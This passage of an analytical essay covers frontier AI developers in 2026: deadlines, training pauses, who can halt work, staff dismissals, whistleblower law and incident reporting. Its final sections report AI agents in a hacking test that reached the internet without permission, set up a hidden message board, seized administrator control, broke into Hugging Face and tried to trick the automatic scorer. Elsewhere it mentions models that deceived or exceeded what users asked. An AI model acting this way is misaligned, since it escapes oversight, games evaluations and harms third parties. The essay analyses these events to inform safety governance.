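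This is the closest any frontier developer has come to a political deadline, since it had an exact time and a heavy penalty. But the dispute was over how the military could use existing models, not how soon Anthropic had to build the next one. It harms safety less directly, by showing every other developer that the government was willing to punish a company for keeping a limit it had set for itself.

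The Genesis Mission sets more deadlines but is less binding. On 24 November 2025 President Trump ordered the energy department to build a computing platform for AI-driven science. He gave it 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to identify the computers it could use, and 270 to "seek to demonstrate" a first version of the platform on one of those challenges. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to take part, but the deadlines apply to the energy secretary rather than to them, and "seek to" requires him only to attempt the demonstration.

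China's "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets may lead a provincial official to hurry chatbots into hospitals before anyone has tested them properly, but they don't set a deadline for developers to finish training a model.

Chinese officials have applied more direct pressure over chips, which seems to have slowed DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. According to the report, the training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips and the launch was delayed.

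The US government has tried to slow companies down too. In June 2026 the White House pushed for limits on the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Combs (2026) reports in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*. Its proposed system for vetting models made some in the industry miss Biden-era regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

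### Rivals and investors

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in November 2026 that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by waiting six weeks.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the choice between racing and slowing down to a game in which two players each make the choice that is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose two developers score 3 each if both slow down and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each developer scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. Real companies have more room to cooperate, because they choose again every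 few months and can slow down in response to a rival slowing down. However, they can see each other's releases but not what a rival is training in private, so it is hard to tell whether the rival has really slowed down.

Competition has also shaped the companies' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), partly because a developer that paused alone might hand the lead to less careful ones. That argument may be right, but all developers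 could use it at the same time to justify not pausing.

The newsletter Obsolete links OpenAI's riskiest recent decisions to the company falling behind Anthropic, and holds Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, most responsible. The order of events fits this account, but it is also most of the evidence offered. The newsletter's writer has a book coming out on how to stop the AI race.

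Investors can set real deadlines, as SoftBank did for OpenAI, although that deadline concerned the company's legal structure. Stock-market listings create looser pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar listings in 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Altman told OpenAI's staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business (TNW, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). A company about to sell shares has good reason to look lean and keep growing, but it also has good reason to avoid a public disaster, so a listing could push it towards either speed or caution.

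### Who has the authority to stop

At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman makes the final decision on most releases. Under the framework the company adopted in April 2025, a group of internal experts assesses the risks and makes recommendations, and then Altman or someone he appoints decides. A board committee can also stop a release. The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* notes that Altman had left that committee by September 2024, so at least he was no longer reviewing his own decisions.

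OpenAI's board may have less power in practice than its formal authority suggests. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A director who wants to block a release now has to consider whether staff and investors would accept that decision.

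Founders hold similar power at Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's 2024 framework gave the final decision to Amodei and a "responsible scaling officer", a post taken by Jared Kaplan, another co-founder. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes. None of these companies has an equivalent of Naval Reactors, whose staff can stop a job in a shipyard without asking the people responsible for finishing it.

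In August 2026, OpenAI gave teams lower in its hierarchy something closer to real authority to stop work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch the company's more capable models whenever they use tools during certain kinds of training and testing. If a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity". The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

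This rule rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Columbia's engineers had to prove danger before anyone would get them a picture of the wing, whereas at OpenAI an unresolved doubt should now be enough to halt the work. The rule is still narrower than the one on an aircraft carrier's deck, where a sailor's own worry is enough, because at OpenAI software has to raise the alarm first. OpenAI also did not promise in its announcement that someone who halts an expensive run by mistake will not suffer for it. In September OpenAI described a further barrier, an alignment evaluation that can block employees from using a new model internally.

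### The Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW that the team still existed, and that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff now divide the work by subject. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, moved to studying self-improving AI.

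There is a reasonable case for the reorganisation. A central risk team can end up recording warnings that nobody acts on, and a specialist who sits beside the engineers may hear about a problem sooner. But that specialist may also depend on the goodwill of people whose product he has to delay. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in the company's framework, which suggests that the reorganisation did not silence anyone completely.

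About two weeks earlier, outside experts said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in might already have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary halt. OpenAI set that threshold and also judges whether a model has crossed it.

High turnover probably weakens that judgement. By mid-August OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and its chief futurist, and a former leader of its safety teams had left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Jain had been in her post for a few weeks at most when she took over the company's hardest safety decisions, whereas the director of Naval Reactors serves for eight years.

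Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team, wrote when he left in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The Financial Times reported that the reshuffles of 2026 also frustrated staff.

### What the companies held back in 2026

The strongest evidence against Leike's description is that, in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time they could have used to get ahead.

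After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and it can learn to earn it by cheating. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during these pauses, Fortune (2026) reported.

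OpenAI also delayed Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged its new safeguards good enough and launched the model within days. The delay lasted about a month, but OpenAI used it for specific work. In tests designed to draw models into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, the previous model attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Those tests ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies in normal use.

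Anthropic took longer to say that it had slowed down. In mid-August it maintained that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

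OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to need further pauses.

Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports Jain's explanation that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. This is the most impressive case of the year because OpenAI cancelled the release over a failed safety test when the model was nearly ready. The managers of Columbia's programme, by contrast, launched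 two more shuttles before their study of the foam was due.

Amodei announced the last of these decisions on 30 November. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from training and running models to projects such as alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, it differs from the summer's training pauses, which all followed something going wrong.

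Critics accept that the pauses happened but doubt that they will last. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", as tbreak reports. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not one-off decisions. Adler's criticism is more useful because outsiders could see the cancelled launch but had to trust the companies about most of the rest. Slower training may also have been a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it appears, because computers that aren't training a model can serve customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

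### Whether staff or leaders applied the brakes

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Willison). They did not ask for an immediate pause. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down together if they had to, since competition made it hard for anyone to slow down alone.

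The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, and nearly 1,400 within weeks. The signers warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*). INSAG's first question for a nuclear worker was whether he understood the task. By signing, well over a thousand people in the industry said publicly that they might soon be unable to answer yes, which is good evidence of a questioning attitude.

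The letter is weaker evidence that the signers can contradict their superiors. Amodei signed it himself, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior scientists at Meta and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Signing a letter that the chief executive has signed takes little courage, and the signers addressed their request to Washington, not to their own managers. Even so, 267 of the first-day signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may only have wanted to avoid publicity, but others may have worried about their careers.

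Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses that followed, but the break-in at Hugging Face had come to light only days before the letter, and either could have led the companies to act. TNW points out that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. Altman explained it on the company's behalf, writing that "we expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress" (quoted by SmarterX). Amodei likewise presented Anthropic's delay as the company's decision.

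On the public evidence, leaders made the decisions to slow or stop work. Such decisions can still improve safety, as they did in China, where flying became safer largely because Yang Yuanyuan chose to restrain its growth. But they depend on a few people who could change their minds when a rival pulls ahead. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best sign of something more durable, because employees or their tests must have produced the bad news and somebody with power listened to it. A harder test would be a case in which an engineer wanted to stop and the chief executive wanted to go on.

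### How Washington responded

The White House did not welcome the idea of a slowdown. By mid-September, Trump had largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering (Hallas, 2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*). His adviser David Sacks called the panic a political ploy by the biggest companies and suggested that one researcher's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Sacks is right that established companies can gain from rules that burden newcomers, but a company that cancels its own launch loses sales, which makes a ploy a less likely explanation.

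Other politicians wanted the companies to go further. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the developers to agree on a common framework for pacing their work (New York State Assembly, 2026). In July, members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. An agreement between the companies could violate competition law, which may be why Anthropic asked for a "lawful" mechanism and why the letter's signers turned to the government.

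The government's AI safety experts work at a Commerce Department centre that is supposed to be independent, but they may be losing some of their distance from politics. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. There is no public sign that this has changed their findings, although similar ties may have discouraged Japan's nuclear regulator from pressing TEPCO before Fukushima.

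## Raising concerns inside AI developers

Since 2024, frontier AI developers have made it easier for former employees to criticise them, and several have promised to protect staff who raise concerns. Those promises are weakest for employees who want to warn someone outside the company. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information, and outsiders still don't know exactly what the researchers are alleged to have done.

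### Exit agreements and the letter of 2024

AI researchers receive much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that they earn, or "vest", over several years. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or mention that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat. Within days the company dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise.

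The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, chose to give up his vested equity so that he could criticise the company, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*. He estimated that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would give up that much to speak, so OpenAI could learn little about employees' concerns from the silence of those who signed.

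On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal.

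The signers wanted companies to stop forbidding criticism and to support a culture of open criticism. They asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. They also wanted companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the OpenAI signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked there.

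OpenAI met part of the first demand when it backed down on exit agreements. The request about independent organisations went largely unanswered, and it became the most important demand in 2026.

### What developers promise in writing

Companies publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can check them for promises to staff and compare them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

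One criterion was risk culture, meaning how far a company builds awareness of risk into everyday work. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each scored 50%.

Another criterion covered speaking up. Most companies again scored 10% or lower, but some did very well:

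| Developer | Speak-up score | What its framework promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports to the responsible scaling officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report is about that officer |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 90% | Anonymous reports and a prompt response |
| Microsoft | 75% | Reporting channels with anonymity and protection from retaliation |
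| xAI | 75% | Protection for whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats to the public |
| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no commitment against retaliation |

Anthropic was also the only company to promise not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. It had used such agreements in some severance deals until 2024.

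These scores measure what companies wrote down, and Stelling and colleagues stress that practice may be better or worse. OpenAI published a separate policy on raising concerns in October 2024 that forbids retaliation, so its staff have more protection on paper than its framework alone suggests. xAI scored 75% for speaking up but only 16% for risk governance as a whole. A company can promise to protect whistleblowers in one sentence, whereas a risk committee or an internal audit department takes money and people. Companies also change their policies, as Anthropic did when it replaced its framework while the researchers were still writing.

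A promise in a framework may still have legal force. Under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, the state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation of a large developer's own framework. It is unclear what would count as a violation, but a vague framework is harder to violate, so the law could encourage developers to write vague ones.

### The European Union's test of a healthy risk culture

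The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to writing safety culture into AI regulation. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the measure on risk culture, and Meta refused to sign.

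Signatories agree to promote a "healthy risk culture" among the people who manage the most serious risks from their models. The code lists examples of what would indicate one:

- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess it have enough independence to do so without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it.
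- People use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds workers every year of its whistleblower policy.
- It does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks.

This approach is much better than asking for a statement of values. The item on reporting channels is especially useful because a manager can't cite a lack of reports as proof that all is well. The approach also doesn't rely on surveys alone, which frightened staff can distort.

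The items are only examples, however, so a company could fall short on one and still argue that its culture is healthy. The promise about retaliation also covers only information given to the authorities, so an employee who takes it to a private research group can't rely on that promise.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

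OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it added that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give the details.

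The researchers gave their own account in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe three rather different cases in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, he tried to follow the company's existing policies, but the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was still working out its rules.

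Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or software can check it for signs of deception. Some new designs could make that reasoning harder to read, and a company that uses one to get ahead puts pressure on the others to follow. The letter says he discussed the work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

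Wang says the company's complaint was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it, but IT did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

All three deny giving The Information, a news site, the material for its article about a less monitorable design. They say the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to cooperate on that problem.

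### Where the two accounts conflict

OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say at least some were still being developed. Both could be right, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing secrets but no clear rule about what an outside investigator needs to see. METR's involvement doesn't prove that Korbak followed the rules, since he could have been authorised to talk to METR and still have told it something he should have withheld.

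OpenAI has good reasons to enforce confidentiality. Rivals and foreign governments would like to know how its models work, and an employee who shares designs because he thinks it will make the world safer may misjudge the risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information in the investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company might reasonably dismiss someone for disclosing that.

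The public doesn't know what the information was, which rules the three broke, or whether anyone had warned them first. It also doesn't know whether colleagues had done the same things without punishment, a question James Reason suggested asking to distinguish a bad act from a bad norm. The researchers mention a rumour about a leaked board-level memo, and say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

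If Wang's account is complete, her case is the most worrying for incident reporting. She made an honest mistake and reported it almost immediately. US aviation's reporting rules would usually protect a pilot who did the same. OpenAI may well know of other conduct it considered serious, but colleagues who have heard only Wang's version could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to report a misdirected email.

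Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals and the communications around them have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The three had just lost their jobs and want others to support them, so their claim shouldn't count as a measurement of the mood at OpenAI. It is still plausible, because people who don't know exactly what is forbidden tend to avoid anything close to it. For example, if the offence was sending METR a diagram of the company's servers and OpenAI doesn't say so, some researchers may stop calling METR, when it would have been enough to stop sending diagrams.

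Earlier cases probably add to the uncertainty. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that his alleged leak was a safety document he had shown to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he thought was sensitive. His account closely resembles Balesni's description of his own work. The similarity could mean that OpenAI had left the rules on sharing unclear for more than two years, or that everyone on its safety teams had reason to know after 2024 that sharing a redacted document could get them dismissed.

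Another dispute followed in February 2026. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* cites a report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

These cases don't prove that OpenAI punishes dissent. It employs thousands of people, some of whom will break rules, and the dismissal of a safety researcher attracts far more attention than most others. But outsiders can't tell whether a dismissal was justified or a pretext when the company keeps its evidence private.

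OpenAI could reduce the damage without discussing anyone's personnel file. It could set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as Korbak and colleagues asked. It could also let the board's safety committee, which received their letter, review the evidence and say publicly whether it agreed with the decision.

### Whom the law protects

A whistleblower law usually protects certain people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain recipients. An employee who doesn't meet all three conditions may have no protection, however serious the danger.

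| Law or bill | People it covers | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or another such employee who can investigate or fix the problem |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any industry | Government or law enforcement, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate |
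| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and former staff, among others | The company's own channel or the authorities, and in some cases the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal bill, as introduced in May 2025) | People who work for AI companies, including contractors | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a superior |

The older California law protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. SB 53 also covers reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. This partly addresses the complaint in the 2024 letter. But the threshold is high, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who thinks a test was sloppy may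 struggle to show that it posed such a danger.

The definition of a covered employee is narrow too. It probably includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it may leave out an engineer who notices a problem while training them. Experience in nuclear power and aviation suggests that the person who notices a fault often has a job other than safety testing.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and normally tell their directors and officers about reports at least every quarter. These rules should prevent a middle manager from burying a warning, although they do not require the directors to agree with it.

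EU law covers more people, and since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Workers can go to the authorities without telling their employer first. They can also go public if they reported to the authorities and got no proper response within the time limit, normally three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. It is less clear how much the directive would help someone in San Francisco who works for an American company.

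### Why telling a private safety group is different

None of these laws lists private research organisations among those an employee can safely tell. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, made this point about California when the dismissals became public. Nolan quotes him as saying he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one.

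Suppose a researcher finds that a new model often hides its real reasoning from the software that monitors it, and reasonably believes that this creates a catastrophic risk. SB 53 would protect her if she told her manager or the attorney general, but not if she took her test results to METR, a research group that might understand them much better than a state lawyer would. EU law might not help either, because giving METR the results privately is neither a report to the authorities nor obviously a disclosure to the public.

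A sensible reason for this limit is that governments can be held to rules about secrets, while anyone, including a competitor, can found a "safety organisation". If the law protected every disclosure to such organisations, a company could hardly control its most dangerous information, such as a method for getting round a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

A legislature or regulator could name a few qualified private organisations and set rules for what AI developers' staff may tell them. The FAA did something similar in 1976 when it arranged for pilots to send safety reports to NASA. Companies can do this sooner by agreeing in writing what an outside evaluator may see and promising not to punish anyone who stays within the agreement.

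Whether staff can speak openly is becoming a more pressing question because developers are agreeing to let in outside evaluators. According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman publicly promised on 12 September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic said the same month that it would let groups such as METR check its safety practices. Evaluators will learn little if staff are unsure what they may tell them.

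SB 53 could still matter to the three researchers because it also protects people who raise concerns with their superiors. If one of them showed that raising concerns contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. ABC News reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He has not published evidence that would settle whether this is true.

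### How many people stay silent

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers in a survey by Movchan Agency, a communications agency, had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Their reasons included fear of an industry blacklist (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%).

It is unclear how many people answered the survey or how the agency found them, so "AI workers" could mean researchers at OpenAI or people who add chatbots to shopping websites. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer. The agency also benefits from a dramatic number, because journalists are more likely to write about it.

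The question was also very broad, covering concerns about accuracy and capability as well as safety, so someone who didn't mention that a demonstration looked too good would count. The 82% also includes people who had stayed silent only once, although 54% said it had happened more than once. Neither figure shows what share of their concerns people kept to themselves. If every worker had ten concerns and independently kept quiet about each with a probability of 16%, about 83% would have stayed silent at least once (1 − 0.84¹⁰) and about 49% more than once. Those results are close to the survey's figures, even though the workers in this example spoke up 84% of the time. The airline crew members reported a much higher rate of silence than in this example, at half of all occasions.

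So the survey is poor evidence about frontier developers. But the answers about equity suggest that money can discourage people from speaking up even without an agreement like OpenAI's. An employee whose shares vest over four years has a lot to lose if dismissed in the second year.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. This is more direct evidence about staff at AI developers than an agency's survey, but "many" could mean thirty people or a thousand. The report also shows that staff are worried, but it doesn't show that they are keeping their concerns to themselves. Both companies responded that safety concerns could slow their releases, so their leaders had evidently heard at least some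 of the staff's concerns.

Better evidence would be easy to collect. A developer could hire outsiders to run the anonymous survey that the EU code suggests, then publish the results by team and rank.

### Staff who disagree in public

People who leave AI companies now criticise them quite freely. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that in one week of February 2026, at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI resigned or announced their departures, several of them publicly. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril". An OpenAI researcher said in the New York Times that she had quit over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could lead to users being manipulated.

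These departures are a sign of progress since 2024, when a critic risked losing vested equity. They are less encouraging as evidence about conditions inside the companies, because employees who voice concerns in a public resignation letter can no longer raise them internally.

Current employees have also become more visible. International Business Times reported that by October 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns to influence AI policy (*OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within*, 2026). According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter, whereas all four who signed the 2024 letter while working there did so anonymously. Signing the 2026 letter carried less risk because OpenAI endorsed it.

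Leaders also sometimes admit problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said publicly that the ability to monitor models' reasoning is fragile and getting worse. A junior researcher can more easily raise a problem that the chief scientist has already acknowledged.

Criticising one's employer by name takes courage. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company in October 2025, after it sent legal demands to non-profit groups that had criticised it. He began his post, "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career", and said that OpenAI's conduct did not seem great. OpenAI did not dismiss him. Four months later, it disbanded the small team he led and made him its chief futurist. He had left that role by August 2026.

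## How AI developers report their own incidents

AI developers must also decide what to tell outsiders when their own models do something dangerous. OpenAI faced this decision at least twice in the summer of 2026. In one case, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI told the public roughly a day after discovering the break-in, but Hugging Face had already announced it. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website, and OpenAI reportedly knew this for weeks before outsiders found out.

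### Six weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without access to the internet. On 26 August OpenAI published a 38-page technical report with these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a message for other agents, and an improvised message board grew from it. |
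| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to connect suspicious activity to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system, and shut it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. |
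| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |

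At least two groups of staff had therefore seen signs of the message board, one about six weeks before the break-in and the other two weeks before. But the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They closed the security holes they had found and let the tests start again.

OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. A security engineer could see an intrusion to clean up, and a researcher could see a model cheating on a test, without either seeing the whole problem. This resembles the structural secrecy that Diane Vaughan described at NASA. OpenAI's explanation is plausible for late May but less so for 27 June, when the responders had already connected the message board, the test and the suspicious network activity, and still thought it unnecessary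 to stop.

OpenAI was more willing to admit fault in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) than in the technical report it published the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the other document that they "should have".

OpenAI estimates that the automated monitoring it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have helped, but its own staff had given it two weeks' warning. OpenAI may therefore gain more from the rules it is adding to its incident response plan, which specify what behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart.

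### Two investigations of the same break-in

OpenAI investigated the break-in with outside help, including from the security company CrowdStrike. It also let in three independent investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

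The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the message board, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hiding the solutions more carefully would do little to stop agents from trying to trick the scorer.

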